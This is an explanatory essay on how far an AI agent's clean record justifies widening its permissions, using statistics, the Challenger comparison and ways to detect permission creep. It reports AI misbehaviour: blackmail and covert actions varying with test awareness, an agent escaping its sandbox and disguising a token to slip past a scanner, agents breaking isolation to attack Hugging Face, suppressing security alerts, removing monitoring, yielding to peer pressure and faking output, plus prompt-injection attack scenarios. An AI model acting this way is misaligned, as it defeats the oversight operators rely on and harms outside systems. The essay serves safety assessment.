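Suppose the 1,000 clean refunds were for $50 each, and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. At the bound of 0.3%, the agent would average three mistakes per 1,000 refunds, which would cost the shop $150. The manager decides that this loss is acceptable.

She then raises the limit to $5,000 so that the agent can refund whole living-room sets. The record is still consistent with three mistakes per 1,000 refunds, but those mistakes would now cost $15,000, even if the agent is as reliable as before. To bring the bound on the loss back down to $150 per 1,000 refunds, she would need to show an error rate below 0.003%, which takes 100,000 refunds without a mistake.

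| Clean refunds so far | Upper bound on error rate | Loss allowed per 1,000 refunds of $50 | Loss allowed per 1,000 refunds of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $1,500 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $150 | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $15 | $1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | $1.50 | $150 |

At 60 refunds a day, the agent takes about 17 days to process its first 1,000 and would take four and a half years to reach 100,000. Raising the limit took one decision, so the stakes can easily grow faster than the evidence that the agent is reliable.

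The dollar figures are upper limits, not forecasts. With the uniform prior, the expected loss is about $50 per 1,000 small refunds and about $5,000 per 1,000 large ones. *The Role of Informative Priors* argues that using a 95% bound to be cautious may backfire when the bound feeds into a later decision, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If an agent has ten permissions with a bound of 0.3% each, the bounds add up to 3%, but all ten error rates are very unlikely to be at their limits at once. A manager choosing between two options should therefore compare expected losses, and use the bound to judge how large the losses could be while remaining consistent with the record. Both measures grow in proportion to the size of the refund.

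### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so serious that even one in 100,000 is too many. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

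Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. A strong prior belief shortens the test needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to claim even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe the claim before she starts.

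Finding and fixing faults along the way doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A refund agent can be far less reliable than flight software, but an agent that can delete a live database might need to be very reliable. Suppose a company would accept one accidental deletion per century. By the rule of three, it would need three centuries of operation at the same workload without an accidental deletion to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Six months without one is almost no statistical evidence about whether the agent meets that standard.

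Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which is that testing may be feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely if engineers can test each one quickly. A system that gets one input a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days to meet the same aviation standard. Office agents are closer to this case than flight computers are, since a company can feed an agent 100,000 simulated refund requests without waiting for real customers. But Butler and Finelli add that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The simulated requests would also have to resemble real ones.

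Regulators have handled the problem in different ways. Western civil aviation authorities accept evidence that developers followed good practice, rather than requiring statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Under British nuclear guidelines described by Littlewood and Strigini, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk of failure had to achieve it through separate safeguards.

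### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors rarely have enough evidence to justify a complete prior. Researchers, many of them at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that makes the system look worst after testing, and the assessor reports that result.

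Assuming less about the prior can greatly increase the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set a modest goal of 99% confidence that the next 46 trials will all be clean. With the uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials are enough. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst about everything else. The same goal then takes between 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials, depending on where they draw the ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the shorter record therefore came from the exact shape of the prior, for which an assessor would seldom have any evidence.

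A single failure raises the requirement to 9,229 trials with the uniform prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative method. If the assessor's initial evidence is too weak, no number of clean trials after a failure will be enough.

Salako and Muhammad also discuss what to do with the record after someone fixes a fault. The same question arises when a team edits an agent's prompt after a mistake. Suppose the agent fails on its 100th trial and the team fixes the problem. If the team resets the count to zero, it needs 4,602 clean trials under the uniform prior. Earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing, in which case the team needs about 9,130 more trials. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix may also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad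 fix can do.

Good prior evidence shortens the incident-free run needed to show that a system is safe. Bishop and colleagues report that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. If the assessor were already 90% confident that the car was about a hundred times safer than that driver, 69 million miles would be enough. Neither distance is practical before launch, so they propose a smaller claim about the chance of completing a limited amount of future operation without an accident. They call that amount the "confidence horizon", and it lengthens as the car operates safely for longer.

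The horizon is measured in amount of work, so the agent reaches it sooner when it is used more heavily. If the shop's record supports another 1,000 refunds at an acceptable risk, they would last about 17 days at 60 refunds a day. During the June sale, at 900 a day, they would last just over a day.

### How agents break the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the next trial is like the earlier ones. Permission creep almost guarantees that it won't be, because each new permission lets the agent do something it has never done before. If an agent has handled 1,000 refunds without an incident but has never rerouted a delivery, *n* is still zero for rerouting.

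An agent that is careful with refunds may also be careful with deliveries, but it is hard to say how much weight its record with refunds deserves. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same question about aircraft, asking whether experience with automatic landing systems should count towards trust in electronic flight controls. They concluded that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software, or two problems, are.

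The mix of tasks can also change within a single permission. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine learning in safety-relevant systems, handles this by estimating a separate failure probability for each type of situation. Suppose 990 of the shop's 1,000 refunds were for simple returns and ten were for disputed damage. The upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3% for all refunds together, but 26% for the disputes alone. If a new courier starts damaging tables and half the tickets become disputes, the overall record is almost no help in predicting how often the agent will fail.

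**Changes to the model or its instructions.** A run without incidents is evidence about the version of the agent that produced it. The supplier may later replace the model, or the shop may rewrite the prompt. The instructions can even change without anyone editing them, as apparently happened when compaction removed Summer Yue's request to wait for approval. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that updating the machine-learning core of a self-driving car also changes which failures its separate safety system has to handle. An update can therefore make a safeguard's record out of date even if the safeguard itself hasn't changed.

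Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be too strict, since a new model is often better than the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions methods for applying evidence from before a change to the new version, if the assessor can justify assuming an improvement. The justification has to cover the task in question. A better average score on a coding benchmark is weak evidence that the new model handles disputed sofas at least as well.

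**Shared errors.** The rule of three assumes that the refunds are independent. Suppose the 1,000 refunds came from only 20 kinds of ticket, and the agent treats every ticket of the same kind the same way. The record then amounts to 20 trials, and the upper bound on the share of kinds it gets wrong is 14%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that workplace agents pose, builds many cases from 76 source tasks. To calculate its margins of error, it resamples whole tasks rather than individual cases, because cases from the same task aren't independent.

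Running ten copies of the agent doesn't provide ten independent records either, because the copies share a model and a prompt. A ticket that confuses one will probably confuse them all. Failures may also come in bursts. Salako and Zhao describe control systems in which one failure makes the next more likely, because the inputs stay in a range that causes failures or the first error corrupts the software's internal state. Similarly, the furniture shop's agent could misread the returns policy and cancel several hundred orders overnight.

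Salako and Zhao found that further clean testing will eventually make an assessor less confident in a system if she starts with too little confidence in it and suspects that test outcomes depend on each other. A long clean run is consistent with a reliable system, but also with an unreliable one whose successes and failures come in long streaks.

Many companies have a second model check the first to catch errors. If each made a mistake once in 10,000 refunds and the mistakes were independent, both would make a mistake on the same refund only once in 100 million. Butler and Finelli warn against multiplying failure rates this way. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are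 harder than others for every version. Two copies of one model would presumably share even more errors than programs written by separate teams.

Ordinary tickets arrive more or less at random, but an attacker looks for a message that works and then sends it as often as he can. An agent that fails on one ordinary ticket in a million might fail every time on that message. An attacker can also wait until the refunds are large enough to justify the effort. A scheme that takes a week to devise isn't worth it for a $50 refund but may well be for a $5,000 one, so the record at $50 may be clean partly because attackers haven't tried.

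**Unnoticed failures.** A run can appear free of incidents because nobody noticed the failures. Customers who are refunded too much, for example, seldom complain. If staff notice only one wrong refund in ten, 1,000 refunds with no known mistakes provide about as much evidence as 100 properly checked refunds with no mistakes. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.3% to 3%, and the loss at that rate on 1,000 refunds of $50 each rises from $150 to $1,500.

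An incident log can also mislead when people notice some kinds of failure more than others. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They show that a log that doesn't distinguish between the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The shop has a similar problem. If the agent refuses a legitimate refund, the customer complains within the hour, but if it pays a fraudulent one, nobody complains. A log built from complaints would therefore contain mostly wrongly refused refunds, which cost the shop less than fraudulent ones.

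### Does a model behave the same when the situation is real?

A model's error rate might also depend on whether it treats its situation as real. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record proves less in the fast simulated testing that Butler and Finelli's exception seems to allow.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the 16 models tested threatened to expose him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

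The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs may explain part of the difference. They had also designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. The result is good evidence that behaviour can vary with how real a situation appears, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary office agent would do harm.

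Another 2025 study, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, came closer to testing cause and effect. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as concealing that it had broken a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model isn't being tested.

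Models can often tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study. Those models are now more than a year old, and the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

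None of these experiments was designed to compare the same model with narrow and with wide access, so they don't show whether a model behaves worse when it has more power. A clean record doesn't show this either. A trustworthy agent and one that would misuse the ability to edit accounts, but has never had it, would both produce the same 1,000 clean refunds. The second agent might be scheming, or it might just have a bad habit that refunds never bring out. Only evidence about account editing, or about how the model works internally, could distinguish the two agents.

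### What a clean record is good for

An agent's record is informative if the same model keeps handling the same kinds of refund under the same limit and checks. A thousand refunds in a row without an error are about 8,500 times more likely at an error rate of 0.1% than at 1%, but only about two and a half times more likely at 0.01% than at 0.1%. The manager has therefore learned that the agent is competent at ordinary refunds, but very little about whether it is exceptionally good at them.

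She may only need the agent to be competent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk when it takes over a job that people do badly. Suppose the shop's employees get 1% of refunds wrong. At that rate, their mistakes on $5,000 refunds would cost $50,000 per 1,000 refunds, well above the $15,000 upper bound based on the agent's record. It would make little sense to keep the agent away from large refunds until it had completed 100,000 without an error. This argument assumes that neither error rate changes with the size of the refund. But employees might be more careful with $5,000 refunds, and fraudsters would certainly be more interested in them.

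The manager could learn more from the mistakes that somebody caught than from 1,000 uneventful refunds. Suppose the agent proposed 1,000 refunds and the staff stopped 12 wrong ones before the money left. The incident record is still clean because no customer was affected, but she can estimate the agent's own error rate at about 1.2%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. She can also see what went wrong. If nine of the 12 involved orders paid for partly with gift cards, she knows to check how the agent handles those orders.

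To work out how many mistakes get through, she also needs to know what share of them the staff catch. If they catch 95% of wrong refunds, 12 catches imply that fewer than one got past them. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, 12 catches imply about 76 unnoticed wrong refunds. She could measure the share by planting some wrong refunds and counting how many the staff stop. But she can safely multiply the agent's error rate by the share the staff miss only if she tests them on the kinds of mistakes the agent really makes, because the hardest tickets may be hard for both the agent and the staff.

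Safety researchers working on self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Bishop and colleagues describe near misses, and times when a human driver has to take over, as "leading indicators" that may give warning before any accident. A major concern for them is establishing how these indicators relate to actual accidents. People also tend to count a lucky escape as a success, as NASA did with the O-rings, so a near miss is useful evidence only if someone records it and finds out why it happened.

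Salako and Zhao found that, in some scenarios, an assessor who suspects that failures cluster can justify more confidence in a system that has failed a few times than in one that has never failed. This seems to be because failures with successes on either side are evidence that one failure doesn't set off the next, and a record without failures can't provide that evidence.

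## Does the comparison with Challenger hold for AI agents?

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, thinks AI companies are misreading their clean records much as NASA misread the shuttle's. He made the comparison in a December 2025 essay, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger argues that language models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in an email or web page the agent reads (prompt injection). Companies still let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time this goes well, so they relax their checks or skip them because "it worked last time". In his view they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

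A clean record may only mean that nobody has attacked the agent, so the best way to check a company's defences is to attack the agent on purpose. Anthropic published the results of such a test in August 2026. The firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts, based on 72 scenarios, to take over a coding agent with planted instructions. None succeeded against three of Anthropic's recent models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate of such attacks is below about 0.4%, or below about 4% if attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

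A real attacker can invent a scenario that wasn't among the 72 tested. Willison suggested a software package with instructions to download some "model files" before running the tests. The download would actually be a program that steals data. He couldn't see how auto mode would catch that, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

### A disaster forecast for 2026

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted "a Challenger disaster" in coding-agent security within the year. He said that many people, including himself, give coding agents almost unlimited access to their computers, and each time nothing goes wrong, they conclude that the practice is fine. The worst case he described was a worm. A planted instruction would take over someone's agent, which would then add the same instruction to the software packages that person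 publishes, infecting the people who install them.

None of the best-known incidents up to mid-November 2026 matches that description. The PocketOS deletion in April involved no attacker. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but no outsider had planted an instruction.

IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes two more OpenAI cases, from October. In one, a coding agent that had been told not to send Slack messages took this to include automated security alerts. It had another agent suppress the alerts to OpenAI's security team, although the second agent had identified the action as unsafe. In the other, an agent told a subagent to preserve monitoring "as appropriate", and the subagent removed it.

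Willison still treated his forecast as unresolved on 8 August, after the Hugging Face attack had become public, and said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong". The attack he described hasn't happened. But the Hugging Face attack arguably counts as a Challenger disaster if the term means an event that makes an industry reconsider its habits, since OpenAI later slowed its own work because of it.

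Willison admits that he makes this prediction every six months and that it keeps turning out wrong. This counts somewhat against Rehberger's argument, because six months without a disaster is some evidence that these attacks are harder, or less profitable, than Willison thought.

### Four mechanisms at the AI companies

Barkett and colleagues made the comparison at greater length in September 2026. They identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four now operate at once in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They discuss these developers rather than the shops and offices that use agents.

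The first mechanism is production pressure. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay. Barkett and colleagues say the burden of proof has already moved to the people who urge caution, as it did at NASA. They cite four works for this, but three date from 2014 to 2018, before any of today's AI products existed. Those three could contain predictions of a race, but not evidence of who bears the burden of proof when companies decide whether to launch a product now.

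The second mechanism, false assurance from prior success, most resembles permission creep. Companies treat good test scores and earlier uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.

Structural secrecy, the third, arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately. Testers may document a dangerous behaviour but lack the authority to delay a release. The main evidence comes from several safety researchers who left these companies and said publicly that they put products ahead of safety. Their testimony is valuable but may not be representative, because people who thought the standards were adequate had no reason to resign over them.

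The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. The similarity is real, but "erosion" seems the wrong word for AI, because Boeing's regulator had decades of authority to lose, whereas Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic".

They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". One would expect the resignations and the repeated changes to safety policies if standards were slipping, but also if companies were learning under difficult conditions.

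### Can timing separate learning from normalization?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for distinguishing learning from normalization. A company that is learning should change its safety policies when it gets new information about safety, and the changes should qualify or strengthen its limits on dangerous capabilities. Under normalization, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. They should also make the language more permissive and entrench clauses that let the company adjust to its competitors. Barkett and colleagues suggest applying the test to the whole public history of each developer's policies, but leave that work to future research.

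It is hard to tell from dates alone why a company changed a policy, because competitive events are so common. If rivals' important releases came at random, about two a month, roughly 86% of policy changes would fall within 30 days after a release, even if the changes and releases were unrelated. Safety incidents have also become frequent enough that many changes will follow both a release and an incident. A researcher would have to look at what changed and what reason the company gave, and decide in advance what would count as a match between a change and an event.

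OpenAI's handling of one internal model is a useful test of the comparison. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work unaided for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff limited access and monitored what the model did. On one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but a public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. Another time, a scanner blocked it from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, so that the scanner wouldn't recognise them, and put them back together later.

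OpenAI paused access because, it said, its tests before deployment had missed failures of this kind. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and that follows the whole session instead of checking each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

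By Barkett and colleagues' test, this looks like learning. OpenAI paused access after new safety information emerged, and restored it only after making a change and checking that change against the original failures. Thiokol handled its loose bolt this way, but not the O-rings. The main weakness is that OpenAI wrote the account, and outsiders can't tell whether competition also influenced when it restored access.

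According to the post, the safeguards still missed some actions in the replays, all of which OpenAI rated as low severity. In one of them, the agent tried to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, and nothing happened because the command timed out. The rating may be fair, since only that machine was at risk. But if the timeout contributed to the rating, OpenAI was treating a lucky escape as a minor event, as people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

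OpenAI also says it has kept adjusting the monitor to cut unnecessary interruptions, because the first version was deliberately cautious. The test matters more for these changes than for the pause, because they loosen a control. They count as learning if each one followed evidence that an interruption had been a false alarm, but look more like normalization if staff were just tired of being interrupted.

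### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

On the date of that post, OpenAI worked out that agents in its security evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions and broke into outside systems while trying to pass a test.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident records several earlier signs. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw some of this forbidden access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a security evaluation, which were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

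On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says more mildly that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

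Structural secrecy fits these events best. Two groups of staff had come across the message boards by the end of June, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. They fixed the hole they knew about and assumed that solved the problem. Mulloy had reasoned similarly in 1985, when he blamed the nozzle ring's failure on a weak pressure test.

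What OpenAI learned from one project also seems not to have carried over to others. It had restored access to its long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so it already knew that a persistent agent might break out of a sandbox. It still ran the July evaluations without its usual safeguards, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, CyberScoop reports.

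There is less evidence that uneventful weeks made anyone complacent. Only about six weeks separated the sightings in May from the escape in July, whereas NASA had years to get used to eroded O-rings. Another plausible explanation for the decision of 27 June is that the evaluation tested whether agents could break into software, so an alert about break-ins may have looked like a sign that the test was working. To judge the decision fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

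*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a simpler view, common among security practitioners, that the companies had failed to take basic precautions. The essay partly supports this view and says that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI never had adequate precautions in its test environment, it didn't drift away from them. But it had a rule that these agents should stay off the internet. Staff saw agents break it in May, and similar work continued, which is at least the first step in Vaughan's sequence.

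The independent investigation can't settle whether the comparison holds, because the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope and the only account of those warning signs is OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did during the attack. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying this. Their agreement with OpenAI left out several subjects, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of the company's own investigation.

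METR also discloses that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Barkett and colleagues would recognise the risk in such a relationship. But OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is more scrutiny than a company's own report would provide.

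OpenAI slowed down after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the attack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber-security in its safety framework. Both are safety information, so the slowdown counts as learning on Barkett and colleagues' test. But it is an easy case, since NASA also stopped flying after it lost Challenger. An organisation's response to small signals that nobody outside can see is much more informative, and OpenAI did worse with those.

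One of OpenAI's later changes addresses the decision of 27 June. According to CyberScoop, problems that staff leave unresolved will now pause the work automatically. Someone will then have to justify continuing, rather than having to justify stopping as before. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, thinks OpenAI has become much quicker to respond, and mentions that it paused its most advanced model after another sandbox escape on 20 September. He also accuses it of disclosing incidents slowly.

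### Agents that follow their teammates

In one message from the July attack, an agent noted that the action was outside its intended scope, but that its "peers" were doing it and it should continue. Check Point, a security company, ran an experiment on this kind of influence. Laurmaa, an engineer there, reports the results in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, which ends by recommending a Check Point product.

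The researchers gave an agent a finance report to complete and forbade it to open the folder that held a file it needed. To obey, it had to report that it was stuck. Before each step it read scripted messages from ten teammates. When teammates argued for breaking the rule, the agent broke it in 9% to 17% of runs, compared with 33% without the arguments. But it broke the rule more often when teammates first agreed to obey and then reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. The rate rose from 44% of runs with no such reversals to 74% with four and 98% with eight. In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason.

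The 44% figure doesn't indicate how often office agents break rules, because the researchers had adjusted the task so that the agent would start out roughly undecided. The increase is large enough to take seriously, though the article doesn't name the model.

The result resembles the normalization of deviance, since a rule has less influence as more members of a group ignore it. But the agent was conforming to what others did within a single task. It had no history of breaking the rule safely, which is essential in Vaughan's account, and the researchers didn't vary whether the teammates got into trouble. A closer test of the comparison would keep the number of rule-breaking teammates the same and change only what happened to them afterwards.

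### How agents differ from the shuttle

NASA had written standards for its booster joints, so anyone reading the files can see when it departed from them. Many people who use agents never had a standard, so they haven't normalized a deviation from one. Marcus, in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, describes amateurs who let coding agents into their files without separate backups, a precaution every experienced programmer should know. A review of exceptions wouldn't help these amateurs, because they don't know they are making any, but software that made separate backups by default would.

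The comparison therefore fits an organisation with a policy better than it fits an individual user. But Barkett and colleagues point out that in a new field, common practice becomes the standard. If most companies let agents act on unread email, a company that does the same deviates only from what security researchers recommend, which is the sort of deviation Rehberger has in mind.

AI agents are much easier than rockets to withdraw and retest. A manager who doubts an agent can limit it to writing drafts again the same afternoon. NASA couldn't repeat a launch at a different temperature to see whether the joint would hold, but OpenAI reran its models under the settings it uses for ChatGPT and found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

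However, OpenAI notes that retesting an agent by replaying a session may give a different result, because models behave somewhat randomly and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. Withdrawing an agent also doesn't undo a data leak. Low costs make it easy to restart agents as well as to stop them. For example, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service, before it understood what they had been doing.

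Finding out why an agent failed is harder than finding out why a shuttle joint did. NASA's inspectors could take a joint apart and measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch. Records of agents are fuller in one respect, because they can include every action and much of the written reasoning. But METR's team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of some command, though only in small trials. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would also have to establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

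A failure that nobody catches in training can change an AI agent as well as the people who run it, whereas erosion in one O-ring didn't make the next more likely to erode. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and that some received a reward when this worked. Such a reward may make a model more likely to take the same shortcut again.

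The same AI model also runs in many places at once, whereas NASA launched one shuttle at a time and could inspect the boosters before the next flight. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same refund agent, each for 1,000 refunds a month, and it makes a disastrous error once in a million refunds. Together the shops would have about one disaster a month, but each shop would have one only every 83 years on average. Nearly every manager would see a clean record and might reasonably give the agent more authority because of it.

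The supplier could notice the pattern and correct the model for all 1,000 shops, which NASA could never do for boosters already in flight. But the supplier would first have to hear about the failures. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation, which would collect errors that look like isolated bad luck to each affected company.

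## How could permission creep be detected?

The furniture shop can find out whether its agent's authority has grown without waiting for another shop's failure, because every grant changes a setting and most approvals leave a record. But someone has to compare those settings and records with a baseline, a dated record of the agent's authority and how people supervised it. The word "low" in the shop's January assessment can't serve as a baseline, because someone reading it in June couldn't work out what the agent was allowed to do in January or how people supervised it.

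### A record of what the agent could do

A baseline should record what the agent could do at launch, for what purpose, who approved it and what checks were in place. Microsoft advises giving each agent a named owner and a written purpose, which lets a later reviewer check whether the agent's job has changed as well as its access. The baseline should also include figures for the checks, such as how many requests each employee reviews per day and how many they refuse.

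A list of tools doesn't fully describe what an agent can do. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies the ways an agent can exceed its authority during a single task. The categories, which also work as a checklist for a baseline, cover the data the agent reads, the tools it uses or combines, the people and systems it affects, and how long the effects last. The shop's baseline would include which fields of a customer's record the agent can read, whether it remembers them after it closes the ticket, and whether it can schedule work for later.

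*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard form for such a record, modelled on the bill of materials that lists a software product's components. The form lists an agent's tools, the scope of its credentials, what it remembers, which actions need approval and which events it logs. A program can compare two versions of an agent's record and report the differences.

Dutta and Moharir tested this by filling in the form for 13 open-source agents and making 33 changes, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging. The program found all 33 and classified each one correctly. This was an easy test, because they made the changes directly in the forms, and comparing two structured files is simple. In a company, the hard part is getting someone to update the form when an administrator widens a role. They acknowledge that their method depends on accurate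 declarations. A company could avoid part of the problem by generating the form from the live settings every night.

Many agents don't keep good enough records for this. Dutta and Moharir also scored the 13 agents on whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from evidence such as logs and version histories. The coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and the agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.0.

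### Why last month is the wrong comparison

Suppose an agent's permissions grow by 10% a month, and the company reviews any agent whose permissions have grown by more than 25%. If the company compares each month with the one before, it sees 10% growth every time and never starts a review, even though the agent has about 3.1 times as many permissions after a year as it had at launch. If the company compares each month with launch instead, it sees growth of 21% after two months and 33% after three, so it starts a review in the third month.

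The baseline should change only after someone has reassessed everything the agent is authorized to do. If every approved grant updates it automatically, reviewers will be comparing the agent's current permissions with last month's instead of those it had at launch.

NASA's handling of foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that managers began Columbia's last mission in 2003 believing that a foam strike was not a safety issue, and that the review before the previous flight had reinforced this belief. Foam loss was normal compared with recent flights, but the shuttle had never met NASA's original debris requirements in more than twenty years of flying.

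### Measures of authority

Five measures cover most of an agent's authority. The table shows how to compute each one, with invented values for the furniture shop.

| Measure | How to compute it | January | End of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of permissions used | Permissions used in the past 90 days, divided by permissions granted | 2 of 2 | 9 of 12 |
| Systems reachable | Systems the agent can act on directly, plus those it can act on through other tools | 1 | 6 |
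| Share of actions that nobody can undo | Irreversible actions in a day, divided by all actions | 0 | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Largest loss from one action | Cost of the worst single action the agent could take now | Near $0 | $20,000 |
| Age of the oldest exception | Today's date minus the date of the grant | No exceptions | 11 weeks |

Cloud providers already sell tools that calculate the share of permissions used. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends comparing an agent's permissions with its activity logs every quarter and removing permissions it no longer needs. The logs must cover a long enough period to include rare jobs, so that the reviewer doesn't remove a permission that is seldom used but still needed, such as one for an annual stock count.

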